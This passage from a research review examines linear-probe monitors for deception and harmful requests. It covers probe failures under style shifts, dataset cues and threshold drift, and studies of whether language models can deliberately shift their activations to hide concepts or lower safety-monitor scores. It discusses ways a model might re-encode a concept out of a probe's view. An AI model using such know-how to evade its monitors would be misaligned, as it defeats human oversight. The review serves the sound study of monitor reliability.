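Kumar tested lie-detection probes on answers in styles they were not trained on. He asked Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, 1,000 factual questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. Probes trained to tell these honest and false answers apart had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar data. He then added a style, such as pirate, childlike, robotic or sarcastic, to both instructions and applied the same probes.

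Average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes the poor result at 27B to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface differences the probe had learned to use.

Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but his control suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The table compares average AUROCs on those four unseen styles.

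| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styles in training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styles in training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles in training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and Kumar attributes the gap between the first two rows to this change. If he is right, almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from reading a better layer and the rest from the styles in the training data. The styles may also have helped indirectly, because he selected the new layer while training the style-varied probe. In either case, the model still represented the difference between the two instructions. Training a style-varied probe at layer 27 would show whether a probe could detect that difference there too.

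More seriously, these probes may not detect deception at all. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these failed lies just as highly as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 at 27B. A classifier that used only word counts scored close to chance, so the probes were not just picking up vocabulary. But the instruction to lie was in the system prompt, and activations at the end of an answer can carry information from the prompt, so the probes may have detected the instruction.

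Kumar acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the instruction, and that training on several styles may only have made them better at this. They may instead detect an intention to deceive, which a model could have even when it fails to lie. The comparison is also imprecise because he counted an answer as a successful lie if the reference answer did not appear in the text. One answer that correctly named World War II counted as a lie because the reference was "WWII".

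Kumar did rule out one other cue, the model's uncertainty about its next word, which might be higher when it answers deceptively. Removing the part of the activations that varied with this uncertainty lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The claim that a single direction captures only part of deception comes from the same study. Kumar used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, and trained probes on the first few.

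| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The first row does not rule out a single direction for deception, although he takes it as a decisive rejection of that idea. The direction along which activations vary most need not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers, and it could mostly reflect the topic of the question. A linear probe trained on 50 components combines them into one weighted sum, which is a projection onto one direction. On this dataset, a single direction other than the largest component was therefore enough for an AUROC of at least 0.994.

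Poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal deception direction. Kumar's 27B probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining on the source data at the target dataset's best layer did not improve average transfer. These results could mean that different kinds of deception have different directions, which would support using a separate probe for each kind. They could also mean that the probe relied on a misleading cue, since an AUROC as low as 0.147 means that something the probe detects was more common in the honest answers.

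### What probes for harmful requests pick up

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem, because researchers usually take the harmful and harmless examples from different collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activations in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmful prompts came from one of two collections of questions, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

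The classifiers' recall on two other collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, ranged from 0% to 43.4%. For Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench.

The researchers asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, and these models got 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts right. The models could therefore recognise the harm, so absence of the concept is an unlikely explanation, although a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked. An offset in the probe's scores is harder to rule out, because the study reports accuracy at a fixed threshold and no AUROC.

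A likely cue is the form of the sentence. The harmful training examples were questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions such as "Write a story". AdvBench also consists of instructions, so a classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would label AdvBench's prompts harmless. Classifiers trained on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words, reached 94–98% accuracy on familiar collections. This supports the explanation, because such accuracy would be surprising if the task required an understanding of harm.

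Wang, Wei and colleagues looked for the cue with three further tests, all on harmless prompts.

| Test | Example or method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed, form kept | "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread" | flagged 63–92% |
| Those prompts paraphrased | a language model changed the phrasing | flagged 0–17% |
| Alarming words in harmless prompts | "How to kill a Python process" | flagged 40–80% |

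Here the classifiers had trained on harmful prompts from the same collections as the altered prompts. The results are good evidence that phrasing and particular words affect the score. The first result changed little when logistic regression or a small neural network replaced the original classifier, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes.

However, these tests show false alarms on harmless questions, which are a different problem from missing harmful requests. The paraphrasing test would have been more informative if the researchers had also paraphrased the harmful originals. If the classifier stopped flagging those too, phrasing would account for most of its score. If it still flagged them, it would also be detecting something about their content. The word-count classifiers that reached 84–100% accuracy on familiar collections are even weaker evidence, because they show only that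 words are enough to separate the collections, and a probe might still use something else.

### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos removed one of these cues by training on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "killing" for both a Python process and a person. Tsatsos also tested each probe on kinds of prompt not in its training data. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on the four base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so the probes were using something beyond vocabulary.

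The probes also transferred between models with almost no loss of AUROC on XSTest, despite rotations of up to 35 degrees. Each base model had two successors: an instruction-tuned chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

Distillation rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos computed 38 of these directions from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How". The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of further training rather than something specific to harm. It was too small to stop a probe from working, and the size of the angle did not predict the change in AUROC. The two smallest rotations, of about 17 degrees, came with changes of +0.006 and +0.027, while rotations of 30 to 35 degrees came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010.

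New prompts caused more trouble than new models. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are harmless, and on 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. At the default threshold, where the probe gives a prompt a 50% probability of being unsafe, the base-model probes flagged:

| Prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59–81% |
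| Harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The probes distinguished toxic prompts from harmless but alarming ones with an AUROC between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. They distinguished the same toxic prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. Only the harmless examples changed, so the lower scores reflect harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from toxic ones, not a weaker signal of harm. These probes partly detect whether a request sounds dangerous. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels, which rely on the benchmark's own moderation.

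Some of the models had a better direction than the one the transferred probe used. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the transferred probe had an AUROC of about 0.755 on OR-Bench, while a probe trained on that model with the same XSTest prompts had 0.815. The transferred probe missed information that the newer model represented linearly.

A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because these had lower scores. This looks like an offset between the datasets, but overfitting may explain part of it. The XSTest threshold must have been above zero, because the default threshold of zero caught far more toxic prompts. Over 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts therefore scored above zero, which is more than the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts would suggest. This could have happened if Tsatsos set the threshold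 on the same prompts used to train the probe, since their scores would be unusually high.

The evidence for an offset between models is clearer. On the distilled versions, the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming but score above the default threshold rose to 38–68%, while AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

### Resetting the threshold

A small shift in scores can have a large effect on a strict threshold. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the false-positive rate at threshold *T* is:

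1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*) / *σ*)

A rate of 1% puts *T* about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 9%. If the spread also grows by a fifth, it becomes 13%. If every score instead falls by one standard deviation, the rate drops to 0.04%, and the monitor misses more harmful prompts without any visible increase in errors on harmless ones.

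Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of a probe's scores explained most of the change in its false-positive rate after a developer updated the model. In 90.5% of 63 cases, the change calculated from these two numbers was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target across nine cases, mostly updates from a base model to its chat version.

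Stored prompts are useful only if they resemble the messages the monitor will receive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that curated collections of instructions can differ substantially from real chatbot conversations, so a threshold that flags 1% of the curated instructions may flag a very different share of the conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports such a mismatch on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents. A threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 out of 75, or 18.67%. If the cases used to set the threshold had been like those it was tested on, the probability of a result that high would have been about 0.2%.

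An operator also needs enough harmless examples to limit the false-positive rate reliably. Suppose the operator sets the threshold just above the highest score among *n* independent harmless prompts. The chance that more than a share *p* of future harmless prompts will exceed it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator needs at least 29 prompts for a maximum false-positive rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One setting in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few even for the 10% target.

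As with a change of language, testing a probe only on harmless prompts cannot reveal a loss of recall. In the worked example, the false-positive rate stays at 2% when the cue disappears from every input, so an operator who checked only harmless traffic would not notice the drop in recall.

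## Whether models can change their own activations on purpose

The probes in the last section failed because of what they had learned from their training data, and no model was hiding anything on purpose. A model that could change its own activations could keep a concept away from the probed direction while writing ordinary text, and someone reading the text would notice nothing.

Researchers have used two methods to test whether models can change their own activations on purpose. In the first, they tell a model to think, or not to think, about a concept while it copies an unrelated sentence. In the second, neurofeedback, they show the model a score computed from its activations and ask it to raise or lower that score. "On purpose" here means only that the activations change as instructed, whether or not the model is aware of them.

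### Thinking about bread while copying a sentence

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave the copying task to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Every prompt asked the model to write out a neutral sentence exactly, such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories." All but the baseline prompt also contained an instruction such as "Think about bread while you write" or "Do not think about bread while you write". They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, including bread, volcanoes and dynasties. The researchers discarded any trial in which the model did not copy the sentence almost exactly, so the written text was nearly the same in every condition.

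To find a direction for bread, they took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then projected the activation *r* of each token the model wrote onto that direction:

*p* = |*r*| cos *θ*

Here |*r*| is the length of the activation and *θ* is its angle to the bread direction. They averaged *p* over the copied sentence and measured the effect of an instruction as:

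*d*′ = (average *p* with the instruction − average *p* without it) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *p* across the 50 sentences when there is no instruction. The first two columns of the table give this effect at each model's best layer, averaged over the ten concepts. The third is the rank correlation between four requested intensities ("Think at intensity 3 out of 4") and the measured ones. The last shows how far the model could confine the concept to a layer named in the prompt.

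| Model | "Think": rise above baseline | "Do not think": fall below baseline | Intensity in the right order | Confined to the named layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −0.012 |
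| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.007 |

Telling a model to think about a concept raised the concept's signal in all 25 models, and by more than five standard deviations in 20 of them. The increases look large partly because the baseline sentences are unrelated to the concept, so their scores vary little. They do not show that the model represents the concept as strongly as it would when writing about it.

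Telling a model not to think about a concept returned the signal roughly to the baseline. In 24 models the result was between −0.35 and 0.56. The positive values mean little, because taking the best of many layers gives a positive number even when there is no effect. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which lowered the signal to 1.45 standard deviations below the baseline but was among the weakest models at raising it.

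Control was also coarse. Models could place a concept in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but they did not start or stop at the exact points requested. They could not restrict it to punctuation or adjectives. No model could choose the layer, and the highest score was 0.054. One likely reason is that the changes appear mainly in the second half of the network, and a later layer cannot alter what an earlier one has computed.

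Kowalski and colleagues combine six such measures into one score from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.538, and the newest models in most families scored lower than their predecessors. But this ranking is little help in judging which models could hide a concept. Under this formula, a model that could neither choose a layer nor push a concept below the baseline could still score 0.59, because the other four measures score how well a model raises or places a concept.

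As far as the researchers know, none of these models was trained for the task. In two Olmo models with published training checkpoints, the combined score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end. Gemma 3 27B kept the requested concept raised in its activations while factoring polynomials, even when harder problems reduced its accuracy from 96% to 11%. Its accuracy was no lower than without the instruction.

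### Why a quiet probe may be correct

Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could detect what the model had been told to think about. They trained probes for each concept on separate text and set the threshold to flag 1% of the copies made without an instruction. In seven of nine models, the probes flagged nearly every trial in which the model was told to think about the concept, but only 5–21% of trials in which it was told not to.

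Three other kinds of monitor showed the same contrast: activation oracles, the Jacobian lens and a natural language autoencoder. The Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, turns activations into words, while the autoencoder describes them in free text. On Gemma 3 27B, the autoencoder named the concept in 32% of the "think" trials and in none of 500 "do not think" trials.

The researchers conclude that models can hide a suppressed concept from all four kinds of monitor. But a model can hide a concept only if it is still using it, and the copying task gives it no reason to. A model can copy a sentence about a late train without representing bread at all. If it does so, the concept is absent and the probe's negative result is correct.

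Every instruction that named a concept also told the model how to think about it, so testing a neutral mention would help settle this. If a remark such as "Bread is on sale today" also left the signal at the baseline, that would mean "do not think" did not suppress the signal, and the whole contrast came from the other instruction raising it.

The concept seems to leave a trace. A recall of 5–21% is well above the false-positive rate of 1%, and if the scores were normally distributed, this would be a rise of 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations. The researchers read each concept at the layer where it was easiest to detect, which may exaggerate the trace.

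They also found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, activations under "do not think" still pointed more towards the concept than at baseline but were shorter, so the two changes partly cancelled out in *p*. For example, if cos *θ* rises by 10% and |*r*| falls by 9%, *p* hardly changes. A probe that first scales every activation to length 1, as Nyoma's lie probe did, would still detect the change in angle.

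### "Avoid bread" as a different representation

A reader commenting on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the forum post that presented the benchmark, offers another explanation for the low probe readings. To follow the instruction "Don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to retain something like "avoid bread", which may lie along a very different direction from "bread" as a topic. The concept would then still be present, but rotated to a direction the probes don't measure.

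The benchmark's creators replied that this was possible but still in the spirit of what they wanted to measure, since the model would be changing its activations when told to. The commenter answered that the results would then support a weaker claim, that different prompts produce different representations of the task. For a monitor, the important question is whether a second representation exists, because a probe for the first would miss it.

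An experiment could look for it directly. A researcher would have the model copy the same sentences under prohibitions on many different concepts, then compute:

*q* = average activation when avoiding bread − average activation when avoiding other concepts

Subtracting the other prohibitions removes what they have in common, such as a general signal that the user has forbidden something. The researcher would also train a classifier to identify the forbidden concept from the activations. They would then test the classifier on new sentences and on prohibitions that describe the concept without naming it.

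If the classifier did no better than chance, the concept would have no linear trace at those tokens and layers. If it succeeded and *q* pointed along the ordinary bread direction, the concept would be present in its usual form but weaker. If it succeeded and *q* was at a large angle to that direction, that would be evidence for a separate "avoid" form, as long as a neutral mention of bread did not produce the same vector.

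The results from Kowalski and colleagues' other monitors are only weak evidence against such a form. They asked the activation oracle whether the model was thinking about the concept, and "no" could be a reasonable answer for a model that was avoiding it. The autoencoder missed the concept in two-thirds of the trials in which the model was supposed to be thinking about it, so its failure to detect the concept in the other trials is not conclusive.

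Copying is also a poor task for finding an "avoid" representation, because the prompt already contains every word the model has to write. Describing a bakery without mentioning bread would be better, since the model would have to apply the prohibition as it generated each word.

### The white bear effect

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used tasks of this kind in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The title refers to psychology experiments which found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. A typical prompt was a request to describe an arctic environment, followed by "Do not mention white bear." Other versions had an instruction to include the bear, an instruction not to mention something unrelated, or no reference to the bear. The study covered 17 concepts, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B.

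Linear probes gave forbidden concepts much higher scores than concepts the prompt did not mention. The table shows average probe scores, from 0 to 1, at the layer where this difference was greatest.

| Tokens included in the average | Layer | Concept not mentioned | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those associated with the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |

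In these two rows, the forbidden concept scores slightly higher than the requested one, as in the human effect. But the researchers chose these layers because the scores for forbidden concepts stood out there. Across models and averaging methods, they found requested concepts scored highest, followed by forbidden ones and then unmentioned ones. They conclude that forbidding a concept leaves it detectable but does not consistently make it stronger than openly mentioning it does.

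This result differs from the copying experiments, in which a forbidden concept returned to the baseline, probably because the two studies used different tokens. Kowalski and colleagues used only the tokens that the model wrote. Ramnauth and Scassellati's averages seem to include the prompt, which contains the words "white bear", and a probe on those words should detect a bear whatever the rest of the sentence tells the model to do.

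When Ramnauth and Scassellati read only the last token, the forbidden concept's score peaked in the first few layers and then declined, while a requested concept's score stayed high. This pattern is closer to the copying result. The two studies suggest that a forbidden concept remains readable in the instruction but fades at the tokens the model writes.

The model may retrieve the concept from the instruction when needed. Some attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in the middle layers attended more to the concept's words when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it. Across all heads, however, attention to those words was slightly lower under prohibition, and selecting the strongest of many heads will always find some large differences.

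Forbidding a concept also affected what the model wrote. The model named the concept in 10.0% of replies when the prompt did not mention it and in none when the prompt forbade it. However, the researchers excluded replies that broke the prohibition from their analyses, and they do not make clear whether they counted before or after doing so. Replies to prompts that forbade the concept were slightly closer in meaning to it than replies to prompts that did not mention it, with a difference in similarity of 0.012, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

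### Learning to move a score

In human neurofeedback, people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it by trial and error. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences 1 or 0 according to where the activations they produced fell along it. The model read up to 256 labelled sentences, then had to produce activations that matched one of the labels.

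In one version, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a sentence chosen at random, so the model could succeed only by processing the same words differently. They measured control as the difference between the average activations for the two labels, divided by the standard deviation of the activations.

Models succeeded in both versions, but the effect was much smaller when they could not choose the words, and close to zero in the early layers. They had the most control along a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. They also had more control along directions that explained much of the variation in activations than along those that explained little. Ji-An and colleagues think this poses a risk for monitors, especially when the text is fixed, because a model might make its activations look moral while processing immoral words.

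One of their own results suggests the control was imprecise. For directions with a lot of variation, labels based on the direction itself usually moved activations along it less than labels based on other directions did. If the models were steering along the direction the labels defined, those labels should have moved activations the most.

### The objection that the model just chooses suitable sentences

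*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) argues that models could pass the first version without any access to their activations. If the sentences with label 1 describe kind acts, a model can continue the pattern by describing another kind act. Its activations will then move in the "moral" direction, as they would if someone else had written the sentence.

They raise a related objection to the version with supplied sentences. After reading the examples, the model may prepare to write something kind, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations when the researchers substitute their own sentence. This matters for whether the model has access to its own states. It matters less for a monitor, which is affected by any shift in its score, even one caused by a leftover plan.

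In their own experiment, Aoki and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it was supposed to maximise. It was not told that the score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions the score was higher for activations on one side of the probe, in others it was higher for the opposite side, and in a third group it was random. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two groups.

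In the middle-layer sentiment results, the probe's output drifted upwards in all three groups, even with random scores. Across all settings, 45 of 120 tests found a significant difference in the expected direction. Half of the 120 tests concerned the model's own judgement of the sentence rather than its activations. All the effects were under half a standard deviation, and 19 of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not have reliable control.

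The word "reliable" matters because the data are better evidence of a small, inconsistent effect than of no effect. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, so 45 significant results are many more than chance should produce, even though tests on neighbouring layers overlap.

### Separating the choice of words from control

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to distinguish between the two explanations. They used 42 scores, most of them chosen so that their relation to the text would be hard to guess. Some measured the activation along a random direction, and others measured how sharply activations changed direction from one token to the next. Each score was scaled so that the middle 98% of ordinary sentences spanned 100 points.

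In the first experiment, a model wrote a new sentence each turn and tried to raise or lower the score. The score came either from its own activations or from those of another model reading the sentence. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with sessions in which the scores were random. The other three models stayed within one point of zero.

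But the two successful models moved other models' scores by about as much as their own. Baldelli and colleagues could predict how far a model would move its own scores from just their estimates of its skill as a writer and how easily its scores moved. Two of the other writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, also failed to move any model's scores, including those of Gemma and Qwen. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed sentences, their scores should have moved no matter which model wrote the sentences. Choosing suitable sentences therefore explains at least part of the 24 points, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

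The second experiment removed that choice. The researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns, so that only the scores in the conversation differed. For each goal they computed

*τ* = average score with real feedback − average score with random feedback

and measured control as *τ*_max − *τ*_min, the gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and those with instructions to lower it. Any effect that real feedback has under both goals cancels out.

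Three of the ten models showed a gap clearly above zero: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Because the text could not change, these three models must have processed the same sentence differently. But the effect is tiny. If the scores of ordinary sentences follow a normal distribution, 100 points cover about 4.7 standard deviations, so even the 1.8-point gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

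This mostly resolves the dispute. Models can shift their activations without choosing the words, as Ji-An and colleagues claimed, although Aoki and colleagues were right that much of the apparent control comes from word choice. How the three models shift their activations without choosing the words is still unknown.

### Trying to lower a safety monitor's score

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the arbitrary scores with six monitors, one each for deception, false statements, immoral actions, negative sentiment, negative emotion and formal style. Each monitor applied a linear classifier to several weighted averages of the answer's activations. They chose sentences that the monitor already flagged, such as a false statement for the false-statement monitor, and had eight models repeat them for 20 turns.

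Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive gap between the two goals, of about one point. Its monitor scores rose under both goals, but more when it was told to raise them than when it was told to lower them. Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the score when instructed to.

Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a mental strategy did not help. For three other models, the instruction to lower the score raised it, producing negative gaps of up to one point, mostly in this condition. This resembles the white bear effect, though the study did not test that explanation.

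Letting the models reason in writing before each reply made the results noisier. The gap for Qwen3.5-27B reached 5 points in the early turns but was negative from the seventh turn on. For the truthfulness monitor alone, the gap stayed positive from the second turn on, as long as the model did not know what the score measured. This positive result comes from one of many combinations of model and monitor, so it needs to be replicated.

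The monitors' scores also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This offset was far larger than any effect of the models' goals. Few real conversations repeat one sentence 20 times, but the result suggests that operators who use a fixed threshold should check how scores change as a conversation lengthens.

In the copying task, a model could keep bread at the baseline because the sentence had nothing to do with bread. In this task, the sentence expressed the concept, so the model had to process a false statement while giving a lower score for falsehood, which no model managed to do. Falsehood and deception are also more abstract than bread. A copying experiment with sentences about bread would show which difference matters more.

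### Strength and encoding

A model could lower a probe's score by weakening the concept (attenuation) or by changing how it encodes the concept (rotation). Only rotation would let the concept stay at full strength without the probe detecting it.

These studies mostly measure how strongly a model represents a concept in its usual form. When a model told to think about bread scores higher along a direction derived from ordinary text about bread, it is representing bread more strongly in that form. If the score falls to the baseline, the model may have stopped representing bread or moved it to an orthogonal direction, since either would lower the projection equally. The shorter activations in Gemma 3 27B could also lower the score, because they would weaken the representation of every concept, including bread.

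The neurofeedback results provide even less evidence about encoding. Most of the 42 scores are not tied to any concept, so moving one by a point or two does not show that the model has changed how it encodes a concept. The safety monitors are tied to concepts, but their scores did not fall, so they provide no evidence of a change in encoding.

To measure a change in encoding, a researcher would have to train a second probe on activations recorded while the model was instructed to hide the concept. The model would have encoded the concept in a different direction if the second probe worked well, the original probe failed, and the angle between them was larger than sampling error would produce. The task would also have to require the concept, as the guessing game required the Taboo models' secret words. Otherwise, the model could evade the original probe by not representing the concept.

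The results so far cover open models following instructions. Aoki and colleagues tested neurofeedback on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues on models of up to 32 billion. Training a model's weights to control its activations can produce stronger effects than instructions or feedback alone. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may score low because their control has shifted to forms that a comparison along single directions does not capture. Their benchmark cannot test this, because it measures each concept only along the direction the model uses when asked to talk about it.

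## Whether a re-encoded concept can still guide behaviour

A concept that has moved away from the probed direction matters only if the model can still act on it, which it may not be able to do. The layers after the probe learned to respond to the concept in its usual form, so they may not respond to a form that the probe does not detect.

### The argument from downstream use

The argument has four steps:

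1. After training, the weights of each layer stay the same, so each layer responds to particular patterns in the residual stream.
2. A concept in an unfamiliar form does not match those patterns, so later layers do not respond to it.
3. The model can therefore use the concept only if some layer first converts it to its usual form.
4. A probe for the usual form can read the converted concept.

If all four steps hold, a linear probe can detect any re-encoded concept that still guides behaviour. The model that reasoned in ROT-13 is consistent with this, because probes built from plain English still responded to its enciphered words.

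Saurez, Lee and Har formalise this argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026). An attention head uses a fixed matrix to copy information between tokens, and the output layer uses another to score possible next words. Both compute weighted sums of the activation *h*. Suppose one such sum, *w* · *h*, recovers a concept in every context. The part of *h* at right angles to *w* does not affect the sum, so every form of the concept must have a component along *w*.

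One study found that indirect descriptions tend to share a direction with the name of the thing they describe. In 91.5% of the attention heads in LLaMA3-8B, the activation for a country's name was more similar to those for descriptions of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other countries.

But the proof assumes that one weighted sum works in every context, which is close to the point in dispute. A model could use one sum to read the usual form and another to read a new form. Also, *w* is the direction used by a component of the model, and a probe may use a different one.

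The proof also covers only linear components, but every transformer layer also contains a small non-linear network. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer model to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Guessing would score about 1%, so the probe detected some of the information but missed most of what the model could use. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes then succeeded.

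### More than one pathway

Step 2 fails if later layers already respond to several encodings of the concept. Suppose a later layer has two units that push the model towards the same output. One is active when the first number in the activation exceeds 1, and the other when the second number does. A concept encoded as (2, 0) activates the first unit, and one encoded as (0, 2) activates the second. A probe along the first axis gives 2 for the first encoding and 0 for the second, but the model behaves the same way in both cases.

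Only training could have produced the second unit, so a second pathway is more plausible for a form common in the training text, such as a major language, than for a code invented during a conversation. The argument applies only while the weights stay fixed, because further training could teach the later layers to respond to a new form.

Refusal may have several pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), cited in Ahnouch and Elaachak's *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026), used a gradient-based search to find several independent refusal directions. They also found that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. Pathways that start separately may therefore meet in a later layer, where a single probe could detect both.

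### Conversion where the probe does not look

Step 4 requires the probe to read the right layer and token. Later layers can usually still access what an earlier layer added to the residual stream, so a probe has a good chance of detecting a converted concept if it reads a layer after the conversion, but no chance if it reads one before. The token matters too. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), linear probes predicted from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct. They did well above chance early in the reasoning and generally improved as the model wrote more, so a monitor that read only the early tokens would get a weaker signal.

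Step 3 has a more basic gap, because a layer could detect the new form and directly add the concept's consequence to the residual stream, such as a push towards a particular answer. The concept's usual form would then never appear in the residual stream, and a probe for that form would not detect it at any layer. This seems more likely for simple associations than for a plan with many steps, because each later step would need its own way of reading the new form.

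### A probe can read more than the model uses

A probe may also respond to parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Suppose that the activation is

*h* = (2*c* + *n*, *n*)

where *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and *n* is random variation from an unrelated feature. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels *n* and leaves exactly 2*c*. But the concept affects only the first number, and a later layer might read only that one. If a new form of the text adds 2 to the second number, the probe's score for the concept falls from 2 to 0, while the later layer receives the same input as before.

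Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing behaviour. They compared a range of directions:

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻)

Σ measures how activations vary within each group of examples, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as the best probe in the example does. When λ is very large, the direction becomes the difference of means. The researchers used each direction as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They scaled the added directions so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

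For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe mapped from one model to another kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria.

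Researchers can also decode a concept equally well from two different directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that trained probes and simple contrast vectors pointed in different directions but sorted three kinds of medical error with almost equal accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). A researcher therefore cannot determine from accuracy which direction, if either, the model uses.

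### Control tasks

The test proposed in the last section for a change in encoding was to train a second probe on re-encoded activations. If that probe works, the researcher first has to rule out that it memorised its training labels.

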